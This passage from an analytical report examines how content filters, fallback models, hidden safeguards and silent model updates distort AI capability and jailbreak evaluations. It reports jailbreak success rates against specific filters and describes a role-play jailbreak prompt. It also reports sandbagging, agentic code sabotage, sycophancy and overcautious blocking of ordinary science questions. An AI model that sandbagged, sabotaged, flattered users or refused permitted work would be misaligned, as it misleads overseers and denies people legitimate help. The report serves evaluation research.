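The way a benchmark counts blocked requests can reverse its result. *EnigmaForge* (2026), a capability benchmark that hides questions in stories, sent 600 requests to Claude Fable 5.1. A filter blocked 585, and one failed for technical reasons. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. If the benchmark counted every missing answer as a failure, the model could score at most 14/600, or about 2%. The 14 answered questions are too few and too far from a random sample to show how well the model would have done on all 600, although several were among the hardest.

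The filters also reacted to how the questions were written. Claude Opus 5 answered none of the 120 requests in the benchmark's formal version but answered some of the prose versions. A researcher comparing the two formats might conclude that the model cannot handle formal notation, when the difference came from blocking by the filters. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 had no such problem, so the cause was neither the testing software nor a rule that Anthropic applies to all its models.

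Researchers have not settled on one way to count these cases. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) compares models' stated safety policies with their behaviour. When Azure's filter blocked a request to OpenAI's o4-mini, the study recorded a refusal and flagged it as a block by the provider. The flag matters because a block by Azure is not evidence of whether o4-mini follows its own rules.

Two studies of content moderation counted a provider's block as the model's own answer. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about posts on the social network Bluesky, and treated a block by Azure or Google as a "yes". The commercial models' scores therefore partly measured their providers' filters, while the open-weight models had no filters to help them. *Harm or Humor* (2026) counted blocked jokes as ones the model had classified as harmful,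 but this made little difference because blocks affected fewer than 1% of samples.

*BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, has a better procedure. It records whether each request led to an ordinary answer, a refusal by the model or a block by the provider. The main analysis counts a block as no disclosure, which is correct for the deployed system. The study also reports how often blocks occurred and repeats the analysis without the blocked requests to see how much they affected the result. The second analysis covers only requests that the filter let through, so it still does not measure how the model would behave without the filter.

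### How far filters can change jailbreak results

Most jailbreak studies have measured attacks on models without filters. Xin and colleagues tested how much difference filters make. They combined five existing collections of harmful prompts, removed near-duplicates and kept 417. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. For example, they paired a prompt for a poem glorifying the Holocaust with one for a poem about the Holocaust. They ran ten published attacks, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, on five small open-weight models and two versions of GPT-4. Another GPT-4 model judged the answers.

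They used six filters: OpenAI's Moderation API, LlamaGuard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with the task of detecting harmful text. They defined their measures as follows, each as a share of all harmful requests:

- Attack success rate: requests for which the judge rates the model's answer harmful, ignoring the filters.
- Input detection rate: requests whose prompt the filter flags.
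- Output detection rate: requests whose answer the filter flags.
- Pass rate: requests for which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer.

Researchers define attack success rate differently. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past both the model and the filter, while the rate in Xin and colleagues' tables describes the model alone. A reader who compared the two rates directly could mistake this difference in definition for a difference in safety.

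Xin and colleagues found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack, and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. However, the pass rate is not the success rate of the whole pipeline. It includes requests that the model refused, since a harmless refusal passes the output filter. The tables do not give a combined rate, but it has to lie within certain limits. If s is the attack success rate and p is the pass rate, then

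max(0, s + p − 1) ≤ success rate through the filter ≤ min(s, p)

These limits are narrow for the TAP attack on Mistral-7B. Without a filter, the attack worked on 98% of requests, so almost every request that passed a filter must also have produced a harmful answer. The table also shows how often each filter flagged harmless prompts.

| Filter | Pass rate for TAP | Success rate through the filter | Harmless prompts flagged |
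|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 28% | 26–28% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 8% | 6–8% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 0–2% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 53–55% | 6% |
| GradSafe (inputs only) | 11% | 9–11% | 12% |
| o3 | 1% | 0–1% | 14% |

The same attack on the same model could therefore succeed more than half the time or almost never, depending on the filter. This is good evidence that testing a model without filters can greatly overstate the risk of a service that uses them.

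At least one of the six filters caught nearly every attack, but a service running all six would also have blocked every harmless prompt in the test, because PromptGuard flagged them all. PromptGuard's near-perfect detection of attacks is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish them from harmless prompts. The strong result for o3 is more meaningful, but o3 flagged one in seven harmless prompts and added about seven seconds and one cent to each request, which might deter a provider from running it on everything. LlamaGuard had the best balance, but several attacks still got past it fairly often.

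The study also cannot show what any provider's service would stop, because the researchers chose the filters. OpenAI makes the Moderation API, but OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents it as a free tool that developers can add to their own applications. Most of the attacks were not designed to get past filters, so someone who knew which filter a service used might do better. Xin and colleagues found that attacks with less obvious wording passed some filters more often. A few of the printed figures are also inconsistent, which makes the broad pattern more trustworthy than any single number. For the PAIR attack on GPT-4-Turbo, the Moderation API flagged 57% of prompts, which leaves at most 43% to pass, but the table gives a pass rate of 50%.

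### Two services with the same score

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of two services. Service A has a strict input filter that passes 20% of them, and its model complies with 60% of the requests that reach it. Service B has a lenient filter that passes 80%, and its model complies with 15% of those. Neither has an output filter. The attack success rates are

A: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

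B: 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12

Both services score 12%, but they got there in very different ways:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests stopped by the filter | 800 | 200 |
| Requests that reached the model | 200 | 800 |
| Refusals by the model | 80 | 680 |
| Harmful answers | 120 | 120 |

If both filters return a stock refusal as ordinary text, the researcher sees 120 harmful answers and 880 refusals from each service and can't tell the two services apart. She needs to know whether each refused request reached the model, which an error code or a reliable stop reason would tell her. She could then divide the harmful answers by the number of requests that reached the model, which gives 120/200 = 60% for A and 120/800 = 15% for B.

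The 60% and 15% compliance rates cover only the requests that passed each filter, so they may differ from the bare models' rates on the full set. Nobody knows what A's model would have done with the 800 blocked requests. Its compliance rate on the full set could be anywhere from 12%, if it had refused them all, to 92%, if it had complied with them all. For B's model, the range is 12% to 32%. In general, if h is the share of all requests that produce harmful answers and b is the share that the filter blocks, the bare model's compliance rate lies between h and h + b.

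The block labels show how each service reached its score, but they do not prove that A's model is less safe, because the two ranges overlap. Filters often block requests that the model would refuse anyway, as the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) states. To the extent that this is true of Service A, its model's true rate would be closer to 12% than to 92%, and the filter would be adding less protection than its 800 blocks suggest. Finding out would require testing the blocked requests without the filter.

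### Errors in both directions

A researcher who does not distinguish the model from the filter may attribute the filter's effect to the model's training, for instance by reporting that Service A's model resists 88% of attacks. This mistake can distort research on training methods. If a provider releases a new model and a new filter on the same day and the attack success rate falls, the new training may look like a breakthrough even if it had no effect on the rate.

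Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of crediting a filter with refusals that the model would have made anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* addresses this problem by including a condition with no added filter for comparison. The researchers ran three of its eight models themselves, using open weights, so that no provider's hidden filter could explain the results for those three. A researcher who has access only to a commercial API may be adding her filter to a system that already has one.

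A filter update can also make an attack seem defeated. Suppose Service B tightens its filter so that it passes 20% of requests instead of 80%, and its model still complies with 15% of those that reach it. The attack success rate falls from 12% to 3%, so a researcher who repeats her old test may report that the provider has fixed the model. But the weights have not changed, and the attack could work again as soon as the provider loosens the filter.

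When attacks that worked in one test of a service fail in a later test, a researcher can look for the cause in the responses if she kept them from both tests. If the failed attacks now return a block label, the filter is the likely cause. If they reach the model and it refuses in its own words, something else has changed, such as the weights or the text that the provider adds to the prompt.

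## Fallback to weaker models and deliberately weakened answers

A provider can pass a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model instead of blocking it. This fallback gives users a helpful reply more often than blocking would, but researchers may get replies from a model they did not ask for.

Fallback makes the weights w depend on the prompt x, so a researcher who changes the prompt may also change the model. If she asks 100 questions about history and 100 about viruses, and finds the virus answers vaguer, the reason may be that a different model wrote them.

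OpenAI announced a related kind of routing in September 2025. ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI expected a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, to handle these conversations better, so this was not a fallback to a weaker model. It still causes the same problem for research, because someone who selects an older model in ChatGPT to study how it treats a user in crisis may get another model's answers at the moments they want to study. In early 2026, OpenAI adopted a fallback to a weaker model for its programming tool Codex, which could send requests to GPT-5.3-Codex that looked like suspicious hacking activity to GPT-5.2 instead.

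### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with additional classifiers. The two have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, which reports the company's tests and safeguards. The classifiers look for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), or building frontier AI models. Anthropic at first treated requests of this last kind differently, which caused a public dispute.

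The response to a flagged request depended on the interface. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. By default, the API refused the request and gave a reason. If the developer had switched on fallback, Opus 4.8 answered and the response recorded the change. In some other interfaces, fallback was automatic and users could not turn it off. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also switched models automatically, but recorded the change only in a separate log event. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered.

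According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers could turn on fallback in the API with one parameter, which was in beta at launch, or have their own software retry the request on another model. Two evaluators could therefore send identical prompts and report very different scores for claude-fable-5 because only one of them had set that parameter.

Fallback also complicates jailbreak results. If an attack on Fable 5 in the app produces working exploit code, but the app's notice shows that Opus 4.8 answered, the attack has beaten Opus 4.8's safeguards and shown little about what Fable 5 would write. Researchers who save only the text would wrongly credit the attack with defeating the stronger model.

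Anthropic could test both Mythos 5, to show the underlying capability, and Fable 5, to show what customers get, while most outside evaluators could test only Fable 5. Anthropic's system card notes which model each evaluation used. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers passed most of the cybersecurity work to that model.

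### Blended and pure scores

An evaluator whose questions trigger fallback has to decide which answers to count. A blended score includes every answer the service returns, whichever model wrote it, while a pure score includes only the named model's answers. To compute a pure score, evaluators can either count the questions the named model did not answer as failures or leave them out.

Vals AI is a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that on launch day the API refused so many questions related to biology and cybersecurity that the company ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, was among the four benchmarks most affected. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on it with the fallback. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place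 to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

The gap has an exact meaning. Every question belongs to one of four groups:

- a: Fable 5 answered it correctly.
- b: Fable 5 answered it wrongly.
- c: Fable 5 refused it, and Opus 4.8 answered it correctly.
- d: Fable 5 refused it, and Opus 4.8 answered it wrongly.

Writing each group as a share of all questions,

score with fallback = a + c = 93.18%

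score with refusals as failures = a = 55.56%

gap = c = 37.62%

The 37.6-point gap is therefore the share of questions, about 75 of the 198, that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. It does not show whether Fable 5 would have answered them correctly.

The two scores also put bounds on Fable 5's refusal rate and its accuracy on the questions it answered. Only 6.82% of questions ended with a wrong answer from either model, so d is between 0 and 6.82%, and the share that Fable 5 refused, c + d, is between 37.6% and 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, a / (a + b), is between 89% and 100%. The same test therefore gives a score of 93% if the fallback model's answers count, 56% if refusals count as wrong, and at least 89% if refusals are left out.

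The first figure roughly reflects the performance a developer gets with fallback enabled, and the second reflects the performance without it. The third comes closest to measuring the performance of the weights, but it covers only the questions that the classifiers let through. They blocked nearly all of Vals AI's biology questions, so the third figure is mostly a score for the other sciences. To compare Fable 5 with another model using this figure, an evaluator would have to score the other model on the same questions.

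An average over many benchmarks can hide the effect of refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests, only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking firm, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. The score of 64.9 that put Fable 5 first includes the fallback answers. Anthropic had said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's covers ordinary use, while the index contains many science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and scored a record 53%. Opus 4.8 can have contributed at most 9 of those 53 points, so most of the score came from Fable 5.

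Blended scores also make a new model look closer to its fallback model than it is. On flagged questions the two systems return answers from the same model, so apart from chance they score the same there. If f is the share of questions flagged and D is the new model's lead on the rest, then

measured lead ≈ (1 − f) × D

If 40% of questions are flagged, as on GPQA Diamond, a 10-point lead on the remaining questions would appear as a 6-point lead overall. With 8% flagged, it would appear as 9.2 points. A blended score can therefore mislead anyone tracking how quickly capabilities grow, because it can make a large advance look small in the subjects where the provider considers it dangerous.

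### When the model changes in the middle of a task

Tests of agents add a difficulty because an agent sends many requests during one task, and a classifier can act on any of them. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) gave agents long professional jobs on virtual machines, such as parsing financial filings or rigging an animated character, and scored the files they produced. Fable 5 in Claude Code earned full marks on 22.0% of tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The main results table does not separate the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over from the rest of Fable 5's score.

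*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* does give a split. It reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, passed 22.8% of those it completed alone, and had a pass rate of 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 stepped in. These figures do not add up to the published total:

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%

A total of 22.0% would require fallback on about 15% of tasks. The 35% may include tasks where the classifier fired but the evaluators did not count Opus 4.8 as taking over, or the figures may come from different sets of runs. The published total is the safer number to cite, and the split is best treated as approximate.

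The test had roughly 150 tasks, so the mismatch is one or two tasks, but Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 by only about three. The split also does not support the claim that fallback cost Fable 5 first place, because Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the tasks it completed alone, slightly below the 23.8% given for GPT-5.5.

A switch between models in mid-task is a bigger problem for misalignment research than for a leaderboard. Misalignment researchers read the record of an agent's run to find the step where it deleted a file it should have kept, or reported a test it never ran. If two models produced the record, the researchers need to know which one was running at that step. Even then, it may be unclear which model is responsible, because Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished job with Fable 5's plan and earlier actions in its context, and may carry out a bad plan that it would not have made.

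Classifiers can block a model well into a run. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests of the next version of the model on biology tasks. In several of the company's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before the block. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a type of data file common in cell biology, which suggests that the file's contents, rather than the researcher's instructions, may have triggered the classifier. A researcher who checks only her own prompts could miss this.

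### How the fallback changed after launch

Anthropic later withdrew Fable 5 temporarily, then re-released it with further safeguards. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares the two releases on Mercor's own tests. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the re-released model solved 54.8% of tasks at the first attempt, about 10 points fewer than before. Almost all of the loss came from the observability half of the benchmark, which involves finding faults from the records of a running system. Scores there fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while scores for integration, which involves building things, fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. On APEX-Agents, a separate test of office work, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

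A general decline in the model would probably have affected all three. A cybersecurity classifier is a more natural explanation, because tracing a fault through a system's records looks a lot like searching for a weakness in it. Someone who had only the total might have reported that Anthropic had made the model worse at programming.

In August, Anthropic made the classifiers less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release it for other subjects while working on a more precise classifier. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. By then Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still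 triggered the fallback. A researcher who repeated the GPQA Diamond test after this update would probably see fewer refusals, and a different model would answer the questions that still triggered the fallback.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is again a general release with added safeguards and has a restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On the API, developers can list more than one fallback model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, the usual fallback, has fallbacks of its own, except for biology and chemistry. An evaluator who uses an Opus model as a baseline therefore also has to check its logs for fallbacks.

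Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to compute all three kinds of score. Vals AI used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and reported how many tasks involved them. The last column below follows from the other figures.

| Test | Blended score | Fallback counted as failure | Only tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86% |
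| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 42% |

On SRE Bench, fallback occurred on 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 alone solved 28 of the other 67 tasks (42%), while the combination of Fable 5.1 and the Opus models solved 32 of the 195 (16%). The blended score of 60 out of 262 (22.9%) carries Fable 5.1's name but mostly reflects the Opus models, or a mixture of them and Fable 5.1.

The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder than the rest, so the 42% and 16% solve rates don't show that Fable 5.1 is more than twice as good at this work as Opus 5. Running Opus 5 on the 67 other tasks would help test this. If it solved about 42% of those too, the difference would be mainly due to the tasks.

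### The safeguard that users could not see

All the fallbacks described so far leave some record, even if only in a log. For requests about building frontier AI models, Anthropic initially chose a method that left no record. According to Section 1.5 of the original system card, Fable 5 would give less effective help with these requests without notifying users.

The hidden weakening covered only frontier model development, although press accounts have differed on whether it also covered distillation. The original wording, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes at length, describes safeguards for "frontier LLM development", with examples such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design. It contrasts these safeguards with the interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts, which users could see.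 A suspected distillation attempt therefore led to an ordinary, visible fallback. Anthropic's current card no longer contains the passage, and its changelog records that the company rewrote the description on 11 June.

The original text named three methods as examples, without specifying which of them Anthropic used on any given request. In prompt modification, the provider adds or changes text before the model reads it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations while it computes an answer. If h is the model's internal state at some point in that computation, v is a direction associated with a certain behaviour and α sets the strength, then the model continues from

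h′ = h + αv

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the rest alone. In a common version, a large weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices that the provider can attach for some requests and detach for others. Prompt modification changes the added text a in the notation used earlier. The other two change what the model computes, with the same practical effect as a change in w. With any of them, the response can carry the same model name and an ordinary stop reason.

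Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Because of this concentration, a few customers could have had a much larger share of their requests weakened. That share would have been around 30% if those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, or around 1% if they were heavy users who sent 3% of it. The published estimate does not show which is closer. Either share would hardly matter for a typical benchmark of general ability, but a research group that trains models to study their safety might well have been among the organisations most affected.

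### Anthropic's reasons and its reversal

Anthropic limited this kind of help out of concern that a model able to speed up AI research would also speed up developers with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic argued that a written ban without enforcement would favour the companies most willing to break it.

Critics objected more strongly to the concealment. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the passage "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, although he found them overly sensitive. He argued that a model that becomes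 less capable without the user being told is misaligned by definition. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a visible fallback here as well, and suspected that the measure served the company's market position more than safety.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests of this kind would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard by varying a request and noting which versions trigger it, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, a hidden safeguard doesn't give them this signal, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly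 and release the model quickly, with very few harmless requests flagged by mistake. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

The reversal thus led to more false positives. Anthropic's August account of its biology classifier shows why visibility tends to increase them. The company sets the boundary to include a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless, so an attacker who finds the edge of the classifier by trial and error is still some distance from the dangerous material. If attackers cannot use trial and error, the provider can make the margin thinner.

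This is a reasonable argument, but the claim of very few false positives was hard for outsiders to test. A biologist whose question about a lab result triggers a visible fallback can complain, and Anthropic can retrain the classifier. An engineer who received slightly worse code in the first days of Fable 5 had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the hidden version could have had many false positives without a single complaint about them. Critics learned about the policy because Anthropic had published it on page 13 of the card.

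### Weakened answers and sandbagging

Safety researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They worry that a model could hide a dangerous ability in a test and so seem safe enough to release. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would have looked the same from the outside, because in both cases a seemingly cooperative model does worse than it could on certain subjects without explaining why. The two cases differ in who decided on the poor performance, which researchers cannot tell from the answers.

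Take a researcher who wants to know whether a model holds back when asked to help build other AI systems. She writes 100 programming tasks about training pipelines and 100 equally difficult tasks about ordinary data processing. The model solves 80 of the ordinary tasks and 60 of the others. One explanation is that the model chooses to fail a quarter of the training tasks it could have solved:

80 × 0.75 = 60

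Another is that the provider's safeguard catches 40 of the 100 training tasks and reduces the success rate on those from 80% to 30%:

60 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.30 = 60

The scores are identical, and repeating the experiment would not help, because the safeguard reacts to the same subject every time. Researchers can normally protect a comparison from changes in the service by mixing the two sets of tasks in random order. That fails here too, because the safeguard responds to the same difference between the sets that the experiment is designed to study.

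For partial evidence, the researcher could tell the model in one run that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use, and in another that it will not. The scores should differ if the model sandbags to avoid restrictions, but not if a safeguard triggered only by the subject lowers them. However, the new wording also reaches the classifier, which may flag more or fewer requests because of it. Reading the model's reasoning would help if it mentioned an intention to fail, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, only an optional summary.

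Researchers also cannot assume that the provider is always responsible for a refusal or a weakened answer. While testing biological capabilities, Anthropic noticed that a version of the model trained without the usual refusals considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. An outside tester could therefore find that the same underlying model is reluctant in one subject because of its training and restricted in another by a safeguard the company added.

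Research on sabotage faces the same ambiguity. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) presents case studies of AI agents that sabotaged code, among other failures. If a similar experiment involved code for training language models, and the provider had secretly limited the model's effectiveness on that subject, a subtle bug could come from either sabotage or the provider's limit. Anthropic expected its measure to have minimal effect on behaviour beyond limiting effectiveness, but it did not say whether the less effective answers might, for example, omit a useful optimisation or contain an error. The original card had a footnote on the alignment properties of models with the hidden safeguards, so Anthropic had evidently considered that the safeguards might bear on its alignment assessment. It removed the footnote after the reversal as no longer relevant.

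A known policy of hidden weakening can also lead researchers to dismiss real sandbagging. Once a provider has announced that it degrades answers on some subjects, researchers who find poor performance on those subjects can attribute it to the policy, even when the model itself is deliberately underperforming.

The clearest test would be to run the same tasks on the same weights with the safeguard switched off. If the shortfall disappears, the safeguard caused it; otherwise the cause must be in the model, the tasks or some other part of the service. Mythos 5 shares Fable 5's weights and lacks its classifiers, so it made this comparison possible in principle, but only vetted partners had access to it. Anthropic could also have answered the question by checking its own records for requests the safeguard had altered. A visible fallback gives every researcher a simpler option, which is to exclude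 the tasks logged as answered by Opus 4.8 and check whether the rest still show a shortfall.

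## Model and serving changes under an unchanged name

Fallback can send two prompts to different models on the same day. A provider can also change the system behind a model name, so the same request may be handled differently from one day to the next.

A provider can change the system behind a model name in three ways. It can point an alias at new weights, usually a further-trained version of the same model. It can retire a model and redirect requests for the old name to another one, which may have a different size and design. Or it can keep the weights and change how its servers run them, on purpose or by mistake. In the earlier notation, the first two change w and the third changes s.

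A provider can make a very small serving change, such as storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of each next token, and Zahran and colleagues' batch-size results suggest that such shifts can switch a few percent of test items between right and wrong.

After an alias update, a researcher can go back to the old version if the provider still offers it as a snapshot, though serving changes can still affect the snapshot. After a redirect, the old model is no longer available from that service, but anyone with enough hardware can still run it if the company published the weights.

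### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known study of such changes, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's March version was right 97.6% of the time and its June version 2.4%. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had deteriorated and took the result as confirmation.

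In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not give the answer away. The March GPT-4 called almost all of these prime as well, while the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. Typically, both models listed the possible divisors and then gave a conclusion without dividing by any of them.

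Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the company does only once. Companies fine-tune models regularly because fine-tuning is cheaper, and this affects which capabilities a model displays. They think an update had changed the answers GPT-4 gave when it could not work out the correct one.

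Chen and his co-authors then revised the test so that half the numbers were composite. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. They also published how each version did on each kind of number, which makes it possible to work out the score for any mix. If q is the share of primes in the test,

score = q × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on composites)

| Test set | March GPT-4 | June GPT-4 | Apparent change |
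|---|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| Only composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 points |

The same two models can thus show a collapse or a large improvement depending on the share of primes, and with about 24% primes they would show no change.

The March model still did more than guess, as it correctly classified 70.4% of the composites in the revised test and nearly all the primes. This seems to conflict with what Narayanan and Kapoor found, but they had removed easy composites, such as the even number 16450, and the revised test included them. The March version probably identified the easy composites and answered "prime" for the rest. The June version labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite.

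The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap appeared only when the March version reasoned and the June version did not. The pattern was clearer in a second task, which was to count the "happy numbers" in a short range (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1). GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. This supports the view that the update changed the model's usual behavior, although nobody showed that a different wording would have brought back the June version's reasoning.

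A safety test that contains only harmful requests has the same flaw as the first set of primes, because a model that starts refusing everything gets a perfect score. PromptGuard caught nearly every attack in a similar way, by flagging harmless prompts too.

### Sensitive questions and one jailbreak prompt

Chen and his co-authors also wrote 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The set contained no harmless questions, so GPT-4's drop could reflect better judgement or a general reluctance to answer. Another of their tests, which used 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, points to reluctance, because the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

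GPT-4's responses to the sensitive questions also shortened from an average of 652 characters to 141. The March version had explained its refusals, but the June version often just apologised and said it couldn't assist. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had deployed a stronger "safety layer". As with the stock refusals described earlier, the wording does not show whether the change was in the weights or in a filter.

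They then repeated the 100 questions with a jailbreak, a prompt for the model to role-play an amoral chatbot without filters. This prompt had the most user votes in a public collection of jailbreaks.

| | Plain questions answered, March | Plain questions answered, June | Answered with the jailbreak, March | Answered with the jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
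| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

With 100 questions, chance could move any of these rates by up to about 10 points, so GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% is too large to be chance. The fall is good evidence that this prompt had become less effective, but weak evidence that GPT-4 had become harder to jailbreak in general. OpenAI could find the most popular jailbreak on the internet as easily as the researchers did, and may have trained the model against it or something very similar. An unpublished attack might have worked as well in June as in March. The researchers also counted direct answers without judging how harmful they were.

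All these comparisons used dated snapshots, which OpenAI offered through its API. This let the researchers run the same version twice to measure how much its answers varied by chance. On the opinion questions, two runs of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% changed between March and June. Narayanan and Kapoor also needed the snapshots to test the March GPT-4 on their composite numbers. With only an alias, readers in July would have had the newer model and could not have checked how the older one behaved. However, according to Normal Tech, OpenAI maintained the snapshots for only a few months.

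### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not return to an earlier snapshot of the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll it back on 28 April, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the rollback to four days after the release.

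OpenAI meant the update to improve the model's default personality, according to its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary of the company's second statement, describes several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, the score used to train the model toward good answers. One was a new signal based on user feedback, which probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's offline evaluations and a limited trial with users both gave good results. Some expert testers had noticed that the model "felt slightly off", but the company gave their concerns too little weight.

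A researcher who studied GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 26 April would have found real misalignment, and would have been right to attribute it to the model's training. A colleague repeating the study a week later would have been testing an earlier version under the same name, and might have doubted the original result. On 28 April, during the rollback, two people using ChatGPT at the same moment could probably have got different versions.

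### ChatGPT compared with the API

Kirgis and colleagues set out to measure this kind of sycophancy in the study of delusions mentioned earlier. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each in the ChatGPT product and through the API. They held 14 conversations of 20 turns in each of these four conditions, 56 in all. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played a trusting user willing to be led into strange ideas. Five of the 14 opening messages suggested mania or psychosis, five concerned conspiracy theories, and four covered topics such as AI consciousness and half-formed scientific theories.

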